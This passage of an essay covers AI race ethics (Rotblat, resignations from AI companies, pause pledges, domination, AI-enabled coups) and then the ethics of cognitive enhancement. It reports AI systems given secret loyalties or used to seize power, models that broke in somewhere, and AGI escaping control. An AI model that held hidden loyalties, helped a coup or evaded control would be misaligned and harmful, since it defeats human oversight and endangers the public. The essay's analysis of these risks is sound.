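The Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the atomic bomb project for a reason much like the race argument. He had persuaded himself that only a threat to retaliate in kind would stop Germany from using a bomb, as he wrote in a passage reproduced by Miller (2005). He never meant his own side to use the bomb, even against Germany. By 1944 he doubted that he should be working on it, but he stayed because the Germans might still find a shortcut. Late that year, according to his account quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he learned that the Germans had given up long before, so he resigned and went back to England.

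The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* describes Rotblat as the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project for moral reasons. The scientists had joined to build the bomb before Germany did, but the others stayed after Germany had dropped out of the race. Some had new reasons, such as ending the war with Japan quickly, but Rotblat later recalled that the reason they gave most often was curiosity about whether the bomb would work.

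His case suggests that anyone who takes part in a race should keep checking whether the rival is really there, and should be able to stop if it isn't. A company with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing contracts would find it hard to stop. According to Mint, Coxon warns that companies use an exaggerated fear of OpenAI and China to justify going faster. But those rivals are certainly building advanced AI, whereas Germany in 1944 was not a real rival, so the justification still has some force.

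Rotblat's resignation did not stop the bomb, which the United States tested the following July. It probably influenced few colleagues either, since he did not explain his reasons publicly until *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985). The main good that came of it was the other useful work he did afterwards, the kind considered in Glover's example of the chemist. He helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, which brought Soviet and Western scientists together to discuss disarmament, and he shared the Nobel Peace Prize with them in 1995.

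### Leaving an AI company, or staying

Coxon was 27 when he resigned from Anthropic, after three years training models there and at OpenAI. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he left before he owned any of its shares. His post accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives" drew more than 125 million views. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with more of the post than he disputed, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang praised Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Some supporters of faster AI saw the resignation as part of a plot to win regulations that would favour the biggest companies.

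Others left around the same time. Joe Benton had quit Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier to join METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

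On 8 October Bengio published an open letter asking safety-minded employees to leave the leading AI companies. He argued that their work was not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicted with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He admitted that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to continue his own research. Bengio also runs LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI and wants to hire such people, so he has an interest in their leaving, although a much smaller one than the companies have in keeping them.

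There is a good case for staying. Bengio grants that employees have far more information and resources than outsiders. If the most worried employees leave, their less worried colleagues will run the tests and interpret the results. Insiders can also speak with an authority that outsiders lack. When Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly confirmed parts of what he had said while still working at Anthropic, which Nolan treats as the difference between Coxon's resignation and earlier ones. Marks wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

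The effect of quitting depends on the job. Coxon made models more capable, so his leaving could only slow that work, if it had any effect. A safety researcher who leaves might make the next model more dangerous, unless the company was using the research mainly to reassure people. Someone who stays should be able to name a decision they changed, or one that would make them leave. Otherwise, their claim that they can do more good from inside is as hard to disprove as the claim that someone else will do the work.

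In an interview for *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (Booth, 2026), Coxon described an atmosphere of "almost resignation" among colleagues who accepted the race and tried to make their own part safe. That attitude makes sense for one person acting alone, but companies cannot easily replace hundreds of skilled people at once. OpenAI's staff showed this in 2023, when their threat to leave helped bring back Sam Altman. Employees could make the same threat over safety. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies took a much milder step, signing a letter that called for tools to slow automated AI development.

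### Promises to pause if others do

Hunt reports in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that Demis Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause in AI development if other companies and countries joined in. If he meant it, he would rather everyone stopped than have Google DeepMind win. The main obstacle to a pause is then a lack of trust, not a wish to win.

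Suppose a company values a joint pause at 10, racing alone while its rival pauses at 8, racing against each other at 4, and pausing alone at 0. It would pause only if it were more than two-thirds sure that its rival would too. Anything that raises its confidence, such as inspections or a law that binds both companies, could end the race without changing what either of them wants. If racing alone were worth 12, the company would race even if it were certain that its rival would pause, and somebody would have to penalize racing to stop it.

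A conditional promise requires nothing of a company until the others accept, so it is weak evidence of sincerity. Hindustan Times reports that the leaders of rival laboratories agreed within days of Coxon's warning that it was time to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic also took steps to pause training while they investigated the break-ins by their models. Yet Nolan reports that OpenAI had started training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August. Hunt, a member of the British House of Lords, sees no sign that companies can pause without governments.

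### Domination, even by the kind

Even if the winner's system works perfectly, it might give its owner enormous power over everyone else.

Domination means being subject to another's unchecked power. The philosopher Philip Pettit, who has done most to develop the idea, illustrates it with a slave whose master is kind. The master never beats the slave or even gives an unwelcome order, but he could, and nobody would stop him. The slave's freedom depends on the master's goodwill, so the slave has to keep him in a good mood and be careful about disagreeing with him.

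A kind ruler with a superintelligence would be in the master's position. He might cure people's diseases and leave them alone, but they would have no way to remove him, appeal his decisions or make him keep a promise. If he changed, or someone worse took over, it would be too late to create checks on the ruler's power. Dictators' deaths have often given their countries a chance to reform, and the life-extending medicine that Bostrom hopes for could remove that chance.

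Critics answer that what matters is how people fare. A ruler who is very unlikely to interfere may leave people freer in practice than a democratic majority that constantly interferes, and a starving person might reasonably prefer a generous dictator to a constitution. Pettit's view allows that starvation may be worse than domination, but it implies that good intentions alone cannot justify a company in taking such power. The same objection applies to a benevolent AI that ruled alone, if people could not correct it.

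### How AI could make a coup easier

Seizing a country usually takes the cooperation of many people, and they can refuse. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, the plot collapsed within three days, partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the work of the people who might refuse.

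"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways AI could help people seize power. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Someone could give a system a secret loyalty that its users never discover. And a small group, perhaps inside an AI company, could have sole access to AI abilities far beyond anyone else's. Heads of companies, heads of government and military officers could all be tempted to seize power, even in current democracies.

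Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI systems refuse to help with illegal seizures of power, that independent experts check them for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions share access to the most capable ones. The coup they describe depends on AI much more capable than present systems, and on armed forces that rely on it heavily. They argue that it could happen but don't show that it is likely. Still, the safeguards would be a small burden compared with the harm from a coup, and they would be much easier to introduce before anyone has the power to refuse them.

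Racing to build artificial general intelligence makes some of its dangers harder to prevent. A government that wants to win might put its best researchers into one secret project, which would keep the technology from foreign spies but also give a few people exclusive control of it.

### Fair shares of wealth and power

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, ask what the winner of a race to build superintelligence would owe everyone else. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk from superintelligence, so they argue that fairness requires giving her a share of the benefits too. They call the general idea a risk compensation principle.

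Sharing the wealth might not cost the winner much. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn calculate that if the world economy grew to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of it could give every person $40,000 a year. In a world that rich, giving away 0.1% instead of nothing would matter far more than giving away 10% instead of 1%.

One argument for an arrangement that spreads power widely is that extra power is worth less and less to ordinary people. Most would rather be certain of controlling one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none, even though the expected number of lives is the same. Since nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence, most people have reason to want such an arrangement.

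Bostrom and colleagues expect AI to weaken several familiar protections. Automated police and surveillance could let a regime survive without support from the public or even other powerful people. An AI that could persuade almost anyone of almost anything would make consent nearly worthless as a test of whether a deal was fair, so people might need their own AI adviser before they could validly agree. They also list legitimacy, political participation and accountability among the principles that AI could undermine.

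However, the same paper gives a reason to concentrate power. If superintelligence made it cheap and easy to build a weapon that could destroy humanity, preventing its use might require worldwide surveillance, or one actor strong enough to stop everyone else. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn want that option to exist if catastrophe is otherwise unavoidable. They do not explain how to ensure that such an actor would give up its powers afterwards.

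Sharing the wealth would not solve this. If the girl in Azerbaijan received $40,000 a year from a foreign company that she could not influence, she would be much richer but still under its power. She would also need a legal right to the money and some say over the people who controlled the system.

### Whether democracies must stay ahead

Fear of domination is also the best reason for a democracy to race to build AGI. If AGI gives its first owner a decisive advantage, an authoritarian government that built it first could impose permanent rule on other countries. A democracy has elections, courts and a free press, which make it less likely to abuse the same advantage. If it gave up AGI and a rival did not, its citizens' freedom would depend on the rival's restraint. Treaties don't always help, since the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly expanded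 its biological weapons programme.

Glover would probably take this argument seriously. He warns that a state could be destroyed if it asks only "what if everyone disarmed?" and ignores what its rivals will actually do. The argument is far stronger for a government than for a company, because a government has a duty to protect its citizens and can be voted out by them. A company that makes this argument should be willing to accept the government's control.

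The argument that a democracy should build AGI first still doesn't justify every kind of race. If either side's AGI could escape control, a democracy that won by skipping precautions might lose its freedom to its own AGI. Hunt adds that leading countries could lose control of military systems that depend on AI. Elections and courts also protect citizens only if they still work once the government has AGI. President Trump said in September that the only guardrail the United States needs is a "strong and smart" president, according to Hindustan Times. Citizens with only that guardrail would depend on the president's goodwill, as a slave depends on a kind master's. And people in other countries cannot vote in American elections, so an American victory could leave most of the world subject to a power it cannot check.

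Rivals have sometimes agreed to hold back. Hunt cites a nuclear arms treaty of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98% of the world's countries have ratified. Bengio recalls that in 1946 the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control, but neither side would leave the arms race first, and the plan failed within a year. The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, though an agreement would need a way to detect secret projects.

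Until there is one, a democracy has good reason to stay strong enough that nobody else can dominate it. That could mean better cyberdefences, tighter security at its laboratories and enough computing power to respond if a rival pulls ahead. Staying strong doesn't require launching a system as soon as one exists. In the racing model, a large lead makes the leader safer only because it lets the leader take more precautions, so a government that uses its lead to go faster loses that benefit.

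## Whether making people more intelligent is wrong

The gravest objections to AGI, that it could cause human extinction or give its owner power over everyone else, don't apply to an implant that improves one healthy adult's memory. Some critics of cognitive enhancement think it would make people lose things they value, such as their relationships or their sense of who they are. Others expect a race in which everybody pays for enhancement to get ahead, but nobody gains an advantage. How urgent these worries are depends on how well enhancement works.

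### What works so far

The clearest evidence is about drugs, and the effects are small. In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues combined the results of placebo-controlled trials in healthy adults who were not short of sleep. Methylphenidate improved performance on mental tests by 0.21 standard deviations on average and modafinil by 0.12, while dextroamphetamine had no reliable effect. A gain of 0.21 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Methylphenidate's largest effect was on recall, where a gain of 0.43 standard deviations would move the same person to about the 67th.

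Better recall in a laboratory may not mean better work. In an experiment published in 2023, Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 healthy adults these three drugs and a placebo on different days, then asked them to pick the most valuable set of items that stayed under a weight limit. On the drugs, participants spent longer and tried more moves, but their moves were worse and they were no more likely to find the best answer.

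The evidence for brain stimulation is weaker still. In 2015 Jared Horvath and colleagues pooled studies of single sessions of weak electrical current applied through the scalp and found no reliable effect on healthy people's thinking, although other researchers criticised how they had combined the results. Violante and Okyere (2024) write in *Can neurotechnology revolutionize cognitive enhancement?* that most technological attempts so far have produced small effects, usually in the laboratory. They add that many findings have not proved robust, and that nobody knows whether any benefit lasts or helps in everyday life.

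RAND's *Governing Augmentative Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), published with the Centre for Future Generations, concludes that no BCI on the market has yet shown robust augmentation beyond normal human abilities in real-world conditions, although BCIs attract the boldest claims. Part of the difficulty, as Gordon and Seth (2024) explain in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, is that the best implants have about 1,000 electrodes, each of which detects only a few of the human cortex's roughly 16 billion neurons. At five neurons per electrode, an implant would pick up about one cortical neuron in three million. Nobody knows which other neurons it would need to reach to improve memory, because mental abilities depend on activity spread across the brain.

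Surgeons currently have no good reason to put an enhancement implant into a healthy brain, because the operation is risky and nobody has demonstrated a benefit. That could change. Violante and Okyere point out that the first motor vehicles were slower than horse-drawn ones. Most of the ethical arguments are about enhancements that would work much better than anything available today.

### Treatment and enhancement

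Danaher's *Enhancement* sets out the two main ways philosophers define enhancement. In the functional sense, an enhancement takes someone beyond the normal human range of some ability, such as by raising their IQ from 100 to 170. In the welfarist sense, which Julian Savulescu and Guy Kahane prefer, an enhancement is any change to a person's biology or psychology that makes their life go better. Antidepressants can therefore count as enhancement in this sense, even though most people would call them treatment.

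Two hypothetical patients show how hard it is to distinguish treatment from enhancement. A mathematician with an exceptional memory has a stroke that leaves her with an average one. A healthy student has had a very poor memory since birth. The same implant would restore the mathematician's exceptional memory and give the student an average one.

In the functional sense, only the mathematician's implant is an enhancement, because it takes her above the normal range. If enhancement means improving a healthy person, only the student's implant counts. In the welfarist sense, both implants count, provided both people end up better off. A doctor would probably call the mathematician's operation treatment, but the student may need the help more.

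So whether something counts as treatment is a poor guide to whether it is right. The distinction between treatment and enhancement still helps insurers decide what to pay for, and regulators normally accept more surgical risk for a sick patient than for a healthy one. The drawback of the welfarist definition is that it makes enhancement good for the person by definition. An implant that gave someone a perfect memory but made him miserable would not count as an enhancement. The arguments below are about raising ability, whether or not the result is good.

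### The reversal test

Many people who want better schools would be uneasy about a safe pill that made everyone more intelligent. They fear that cleverer people would be more easily bored, more competitive or better at inventing weapons. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suspect that much of this unease is status quo bias, an irrational preference for whatever already exists. They cite a survey that asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with reliable service, 60% chose to keep it and 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other customers had. Of the customers with unreliable service, 58% chose to keep it and 6% chose the reliable service.

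The reversal test checks for status quo bias. Suppose a safe and cheap treatment would raise everyone's intelligence by five IQ points, and a critic thinks the overall result would be bad. Hardly anyone thinks it would be good to lower everyone's intelligence by five points instead. A critic who agrees must believe that human intelligence is now at a peak, where a small step in either direction makes things worse. Few possible levels can be peaks, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were one, and the critic should explain why we should believe it is.

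Bostrom and Ord consider four reasons why making people more intelligent might be wrong. The first is that evolution has already found the best level of intelligence. They reply that evolution favours whatever spreads genes, which may not make people happy, and that conditions have changed. A bigger brain needs more food and makes birth more dangerous, but most people now have enough to eat, and surgeons can perform caesareans.

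A critic could also object that adapting to the change would take work. For example, schools would have to rewrite their courses for quicker pupils. The work of switching is a fair reason for the United States not to adopt the metric system, even if metric units are better. But schools would have to do this work only once, and the benefits of greater intelligence would last.

Risk is a more serious explanation, since the possible losses from greater intelligence may be much larger than the possible gains. Bostrom and Ord answer that surprises can be good as well as bad. If a group of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had debated whether to become as clever as we are, they could not have foreseen benefits such as literature, music and medicine, or dangers such as nuclear weapons. Bostrom and Ord think greater intelligence would help people prevent disasters, but it might also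 help them cause new ones, as Klotz argues about intelligence in general. This is a question of fact that the reversal test cannot answer.

The last explanation relies on a person-affecting view. If only people who will exist anyway matter, there may be no reason to create cleverer children. Bostrom and Ord reply that people alive now would benefit from a more capable younger generation, which could invent cures and support them in old age. They add that most adults would be horrified at making themselves slightly less intelligent by eating lead paint, and so should be glad to become slightly more intelligent.

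To deal with all four explanations at once, Bostrom and Ord propose a double reversal test:

1. A poison gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage in everyone. Nobody can remove it.
2. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage. It seems clearly right to use it.
3. Years later the poison is about to disappear. Because the therapy is permanent, people will become cleverer than they ever were.
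4. It would be absurd to add fresh poison to stop this.
5. The result is the same as if people had used the therapy without any poisoning, so that would have been good too.

This is a strong argument for small, safe improvements that everyone can have, but it does not apply to every change. Bostrom and Ord accept that making everybody four inches taller might bring no benefit to justify the cost of new clothes and doorways. They also set aside rights, and they admit in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because an optimal level is more likely to lie within a wide range than a narrow one. In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) argues that critics can meet the burden of proof in a way that Bostrom and Ord overlook, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they suppose.

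### Sandel on giftedness

The philosopher Michael Sandel's objection is to the attitude behind enhancement more than to its results. His 2004 essay *The Case against Perfection* argues roughly as follows:

1. Our talents are partly a gift, in the sense that we did not create them.
2. Remembering this keeps successful people humble, spares everyone from being responsible for everything about themselves, and gives the lucky a reason to share with the unlucky.
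3. Enhancement encourages people to see talents as something they chose and control.
4. Therefore enhancement threatens humility and solidarity, and it burdens people with too much responsibility.

Nobody treats a brain tumour as a gift, which is an obvious difficulty for Sandel's argument. He accepts medicine because it restores health and does not try to master nature. His argument therefore depends on the line between treatment and enhancement, and he would have to explain why the student should accept a poor memory as a gift when the mathematician need not.

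Critics also ask how enhancement differs from private tutors and expensive schools. Sandel is consistent, since he dislikes that kind of ambitious parenting too. Bostrom and Ord concede that he may therefore pass their reversal test. He seems to think that parents should have less influence over what their children become, so he isn't defending the present level as ideal.

Sandel's premise about humility is less convincing. Many successful people already believe that they earned everything they have. Someone whose memory came from an implant would have an unusually clear reason to think otherwise, because an engineer designed the implant. Gordon and Seth report that Sandel himself expects admiration to shift from the person who uses a powerful enhancement to the person who made it. If he is right, users should find it harder to take credit for their abilities.

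Sandel's claim about responsibility is more convincing. He worries about "hyperagency", in which people control so much about themselves that they have no excuse for failing. Nobody now blames a surgeon for having an ordinary memory, but if she had declined a safe memory drug, a patient's family might well blame her for forgetting something. Sandel's argument gives people a reason to think about what kind of society they want, but a bad attitude is seldom enough to justify a ban.

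### Agar on how much is too much

The philosopher Nicholas Agar supports moderate enhancement and opposes radical enhancement, which would take people far beyond what any human can do. He argues partly from the difference between external and internal goods. In chess, tournament prize money is an external good, and the experience of slowly becoming a great player is an internal one. A brain implant that played perfect chess would help its owner win the money but would remove that experience.

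A reviewer of Agar's *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts part of this. The reviewer argues that players who all had the same chess chip could still show ingenuity, unless the chip contained every possible game. But the reviewer allows that someone who never had to learn might lack something valuable.

Agar's more troubling argument is about relationships. In *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, aliens replace humans with "pod people", who have no emotions and are perfectly content. Agar thinks it would be a mistake for a human to become one, even if he knew he would be glad afterwards, because he would no longer care about what matters to him now. Radical enhancement could change people's values similarly. If a woman became vastly more intelligent and her husband did not, she might find their conversations as limited as an adult finds conversations with a small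 child. If both did, their interests might diverge.

Agar and McDonald's *Human Enhancement and the Story of Job* (2017) draws on the biblical story in which Job loses his ten children and later has ten more. Few parents would think the new children made up for the loss, however splendid they were. Agar and McDonald call a change transformative if it significantly alters the value someone places on their experiences or achievements. They argue that the risk of losing existing relationships gives almost everyone a compelling reason to refuse too much enhancement.

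Davies (2017), in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, relates this to the philosopher G. A. Cohen's view that we have some reason to keep a valuable thing even if we could replace it with a better one. For example, people do not leave their friends whenever they meet somebody funnier. This view may also answer the reversal test, since a person can want to keep what she has without believing it is the best possible.

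Davies still thinks Agar goes too far. A woman who outgrew Bach would probably love more complex music, and if her husband's mind had grown too, he might love it with her. Even if he stayed as he was, they could still enjoy food, sex, sport and travel together. Some marriages keep their value when one partner develops dementia, although Davies admits the comparison is imperfect, partly because a partner with dementia is less aware of the gap. He also notes that some people care little about their present relationships, or dislike who they are. Since only very powerful enhancements would threaten relationships, the benefits might be large enough to make up for the loss.

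These replies don't answer another of Agar's worries, which is that if becoming cleverer is always good for you, you might never have a reason to stop, and so never reach the settled period that adulthood now provides. Davies compares this to an endless beach that gets slightly better the further you walk. Someone who always kept walking would never sit down and enjoy it. But most people can decide that one spot is good enough, even if the choice is a little arbitrary, and Davies sees no reason why we would have to stop at the current level of human intelligence.

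Agar's argument gives each person a reason to be careful about radical enhancement, and a couple a reason to decide together. It doesn't show that the state should forbid it, just as the damage ambition does to some marriages doesn't justify banning demanding careers. The argument also doesn't count against moderate enhancement, which Agar accepts.

### Selfhood, achievement and sameness

Even a moderate enhancement might make someone less authentic, or less true to themselves. Gordon and Seth show that this depends on what a self is. If your true self is a fixed set of core traits, an implant that changes those traits makes you less authentic. If authenticity means living by values you have thought about and endorsed, an implant that serves those values does not make you less authentic. Gordon and Seth also describe a third view, increasingly common among philosophers and scientists who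 study consciousness, that there is no single stable self and everyone is always changing.

They give the example of a person who gets an implant to get rid of an addictive personality. That seems harmless, and many people would call it becoming more truly oneself. But suppose the wish to change came from an implant the person already had, perhaps one whose maker profits from upgrades. The person would sincerely endorse the change, so asking whether they agreed with it would not reveal the problem. Switching the implant off for a month, if that were safe, and then asking again would be more informative. This makes an implant that nobody can switch off more worrying, even apart from the medical risks.

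Another concern is that enhancement would diminish achievements. Gordon and Seth imagine two mathematicians who independently find the same proof, one with the help of an implant. She deserves most of the credit if the implant only let her hold more steps in mind at once, because she still had to find the proof, but less if it supplied the crucial idea. How the work was done matters little to people who just need the result, such as a patient whose surgeon has successfully removed a tumour.

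Widespread use of implants could also make people think alike. An implant's software might work best with the patterns of thought most common in its training data, and users might gradually adapt to it. Gordon and Seth cite evidence that teams whose members think differently are better at solving problems. Perhaps users would keep their old habits of thought, just as people who learn a second language do not forget their first. But learning a language is usually deliberate, while an implant might change how people think without their noticing. Researchers would need to test for this before millions of people used the same device.

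### When everybody pays

A positional good is one whose value to you depends on other people having less of it. Being first in a queue is purely positional, because not everyone can be first. Some critics think intelligence is much the same. Bostrom and Ord quote the bioethicist Søren Holm, who asks what the status of Eton, Oxford and Cambridge would be "if all could go there".

In a hypothetical case, 1,000 equally able students compete for 100 university places, each worth $50,000 to whoever gets it. Each student has a 10% chance of a place, worth $5,000 on average. Then a drug that raises exam scores by ten points goes on sale for $2,000. The table shows one student's chance of a place and the average value of that chance, minus the price of the drug if the student buys it.

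| | The student buys the drug | The student does not |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else buys it | 20%, worth $8,000 | 10%, worth $5,000 |
| Everyone else buys it | 10%, worth $3,000 | 4%, worth $2,000 |

Each student is better off buying the drug, whatever the others do. So everybody buys it, all the scores rise by ten points, and each student still has a 10% chance. Together they have spent $2 million, and nobody's rank has improved. They would all be better off if the university could enforce a ban on the drug.

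The calculation changes if the drug also makes people better at their work. Suppose the 100 successful students become doctors, and each doctor's improved memory is worth an extra $30,000 to their patients. The drug then produces $3 million of benefit for $2 million of spending, even though the students' competition is as futile as before. In this example, the drug is worth having if each doctor's patients gain more than $20,000, and that threshold would be lower if the 900 unsuccessful students also did better work elsewhere.

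Most mental abilities are partly positional and partly useful in themselves. Reading once gave a few people a large advantage over everyone else. It no longer does in rich countries, but it is still useful. A better memory would likewise help people learn languages and recognise diseases even if everybody had one. Holm's question about Oxford is a good one about status, but it leaves out what people learn there. By contrast, a drug that makes people work longer without finding better answers, as in Bowman's experiment, could lengthen everyone's working day without producing anything more.

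This distinction affects the usual remedy for unfairness. Danaher says that outside sport it is often better to level up, by giving everyone an advantage, than to level down by taking it away. He is right about abilities that are useful in themselves. But if an enhancement only improves people's rank, giving it to everyone leaves their ranks unchanged and still costs money. A critic of such an enhancement can also pass the reversal test without claiming that human intelligence is at a peak, because it is a waste to spend $2 million either raising or lowering all the scores equally.

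If only rich people can afford an enhancement, its positional effects do not cancel out. Gordon and Seth describe a loop in which wealth buys ability, ability brings more wealth, and the gap between enhanced and unenhanced people keeps growing. Prices might fall, as they did for mobile phones, but the first users could be far ahead by then. In reply, Bostrom and Ord apply their test and ask whether the world would be better if the rich suffered slight brain damage. If not, they say, critics should explain why making the rich slightly cleverer would be bad. They also ask whether it would have been better to teach nobody to read when only elites went to school.

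These are good replies to anyone who would rather nobody had the enhancement. They are weaker against someone who thinks the rich would use greater ability to keep others down. That person might consistently want to reduce the advantage of the rich a little, though preferably through taxes rather than by impairing their brains. Bostrom and Ord suggest that public health services could offer the enhancement cheaply, which would be better than a ban or an unregulated market if the enhancement improved people's work.

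### Sparrow's enhanced rat race

Even an enhancement that everybody could afford might go out of date. In *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, Sparrow (2015) asks what would happen if enhancements improved as fast as phones and cameras. Within five years a state-of-the-art enhancement would seem clumsy, and within ten it might no longer work. Sparrow calls the result an "enhanced rat race", in which each group of young adults would have better enhancements than the last, so people in their late twenties would already be falling behind.

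People could not always replace an outdated enhancement the way they replace an old phone. Genetic changes to an embryo are possible only once. Some implants may work only if a child gets them while the brain is still developing, which is when doctors recommend cochlear implants for children born deaf. Enhancing children this early would again raise the problem of their consent. In adults, scars from earlier brain surgery may rule out a newer device. Many people would also spend their savings on their first enhancement and be unable to afford a second. A government could pay, but it would have to replace the whole population's enhancements every few years.

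Suppose each year's new implants raised ability by three points more than those of the year before, and nobody could upgrade. A woman who got the latest implant at 22 would be ahead of everyone older, but by 32 she would be 30 points behind the new 22-year-olds. Her memory would be as good as ever, and far better than without the implant, but she would be competing for jobs with people who could do things she could not. Sparrow says people now spend perhaps 20 to 30 years near their peak relative to others. In his scenario that period would shrink to two or three years, and people would have to work furiously while it lasted.

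The argument applies even if people want the implants for their real benefits, such as understanding more, because they could still end up in the race. Sparrow concludes that it could be rational to prefer a ban on enhancements when the harm from competition outweighs their benefits.

Sparrow acknowledges that his argument depends heavily on the speed of progress. If enhancements improved only over decades, people would lose their lead at about the rate they do now. The evidence so far suggests slow progress, as methylphenidate has been on the market since the 1950s and still produces only small gains. Sparrow replies that slow progress would probably never produce powerful enhancements, so anyone who expects them should also expect the race. That doesn't quite follow, because slow progress could add up over a long period, or a pause could follow a single breakthrough.

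People with obsolete enhancements would also benefit from what people with newer ones produced. The woman with the ten-year-old implant might lose a promotion but later survive cancer because of a drug that her younger rivals discovered. Whether she is worse off overall depends on how much of life is competitive. Regulators could reduce the danger of obsolescence without a ban by approving only implants that surgeons can safely remove and replace. This rule would not help people who were genetically enhanced as embryos, so Sparrow's argument is strongest against genetic enhancement.

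### Pressure from employers and armies

Competition can make a choice less free even when nobody gives an order. Khan and Aziz (2019), in *Transcending the brain*, argue that a choice to use neurotechnology is fully autonomous only if the person is free from pressure. They give the example of athletes who might feel they have to use brain stimulation because of political expectations and their own years of training. This standard is too strict, because hardly anyone chooses a career or a university without some pressure. It should instead consider how much a person would lose by refusing and how dangerous the enhancement is. Pressure from an employer to learn a new computer program, for example, is less serious than pressure to have surgery.

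Some pressure to use enhancement is easiest to justify when other people's lives are at stake. Danaher thinks that if a drug made surgeons better at operating without seriously risking their health, patients might justifiably demand that surgeons take it. But he warns that enhancement could also raise expectations until people worked longer hours and became more anxious. A hospital could use the drug to make operations safer, but it could also use it to staff a shift with one surgeon instead of two.

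Psychologists and sociologists have used vignettes, short stories that differ between readers in only a few details, to test how ordinary people react to such situations. For *Bottom Up Ethics* (2018), Bard, Gaskell and colleagues surveyed 11,716 adults online in ten European countries and the United States in early 2016. Each person read one story about an employee at a big company and one about a university student. Both characters hear of something that improves healthy people's mental abilities and decide to try it. The only known side effect is occasional insomnia in the employee's story and a headache in the student's.

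The researchers randomly varied four details: whether the character was a man or a woman, whether the character was doing well or badly, whether the enhancer was a pill or a device that sends a weak current through the scalp, and whether it promised an improvement of 10% or 50%. They asked readers to rate, on an 11-point scale, whether they would make the same choice. The table shows how much each detail changed the average answer.

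| Change to the story | Employee | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Doing well instead of badly | −0.36 | −0.27 |
| 50% improvement instead of 10% | +0.31 | +0.34 |
| Pill instead of device | No reliable difference | −0.29 |
| Man instead of woman | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

People were slightly more willing to use an enhancer to avoid failure than to improve on success. They seem to see saving someone from failure as a little like medical treatment, even when the person is healthy. But all these effects were small, and the four details together explained less than 1% of the variation in answers. Once Bard and colleagues added people's age, sex, education and general attitudes to enhancement, they could explain more than a quarter of it, and those attitudes mattered far more than the details of the story.

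Those attitudes were often mixed. About 68% agreed that trying to overcome the limits of body and mind is part of human nature, but 69% thought achievements should come from people's own effort and not from pills and devices. Some 58% expected enhancement to increase competition, and 66% said people need protection from pressure to use it. Just 21% agreed that enhancement might become the only way to cope as life gets more pressured. About three-quarters said it should never be used on children.

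The experiment is weaker evidence about pressure itself, because the employee's boss comments on his work but never suggests an enhancer, and no colleague is using one. A reader at home also has nothing to lose by saying no. Bard and colleagues summarise an earlier series of experiments by Sebastian Sattler and colleagues, in which peer pressure was one factor in how acceptable students found such drugs, although two-thirds of the students said they would never take one.

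Soldiers are less free than employees to refuse enhancement. In April 2002 an American fighter pilot mistakenly bombed Canadian troops in Afghanistan, killing four. He and his flight leader had taken dextroamphetamine, which the US Air Force supplied to keep pilots awake. Taking it was officially voluntary, but commanders could ground a pilot who declined, and the two men's lawyers argued that this amounted to pressure. The Air Force denied that the drug was to blame.

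Military neurotechnology is still at an early stage. *AI-powered military neurotech* (Sternstein, January 2026) reports a $1.2 million project in which Neurable and the US Air Force are studying whether headphones with electrodes can track service members' mental fitness. The headphones would monitor soldiers rather than enhance them, but a commander who can see that a soldier's attention is fading has a new reason to want a way to restore it. *The Brain as a Battlefield* (Rickli, Knappe and colleagues, 2026) reports that armed forces are also interested in enhancement, and that nobody yet knows whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

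A soldier's consent to an implant would mean little if refusing could end a career, so armies would need a rule that nobody loses a post or promotion for saying no. UNESCO's rules on neurotechnology also address enhancement, but armies have a particular reason to resist such limits. Military advantage depends largely on how an army compares with its rivals. If two rival air forces give all their pilots the same implant, neither gains an edge, but all the pilots have had brain surgery and each air force would still be afraid to stop first.

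## Raising human intelligence before or instead of building AGI

Debates about enhancing human intelligence and building AI are partly about which should come first. Armies might want brain implants to keep up with other armies, and Elon Musk thinks everybody else will need them to keep up with AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anybody builds it soon, want governments to halt AI development while science produces people clever enough to make it safe. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu warn that making people cleverer could itself help cause a catastrophe.

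### Keeping pace with AI

Musk's case for implants goes roughly like this:

1. AI will come to think faster and better than any person.
2. People who can't keep up with it will lose control of their own future.
3. What holds people back is the slow link between brain and computer, since they mostly type and talk.
4. An implant could make that link much faster.
5. Therefore people should have implants.

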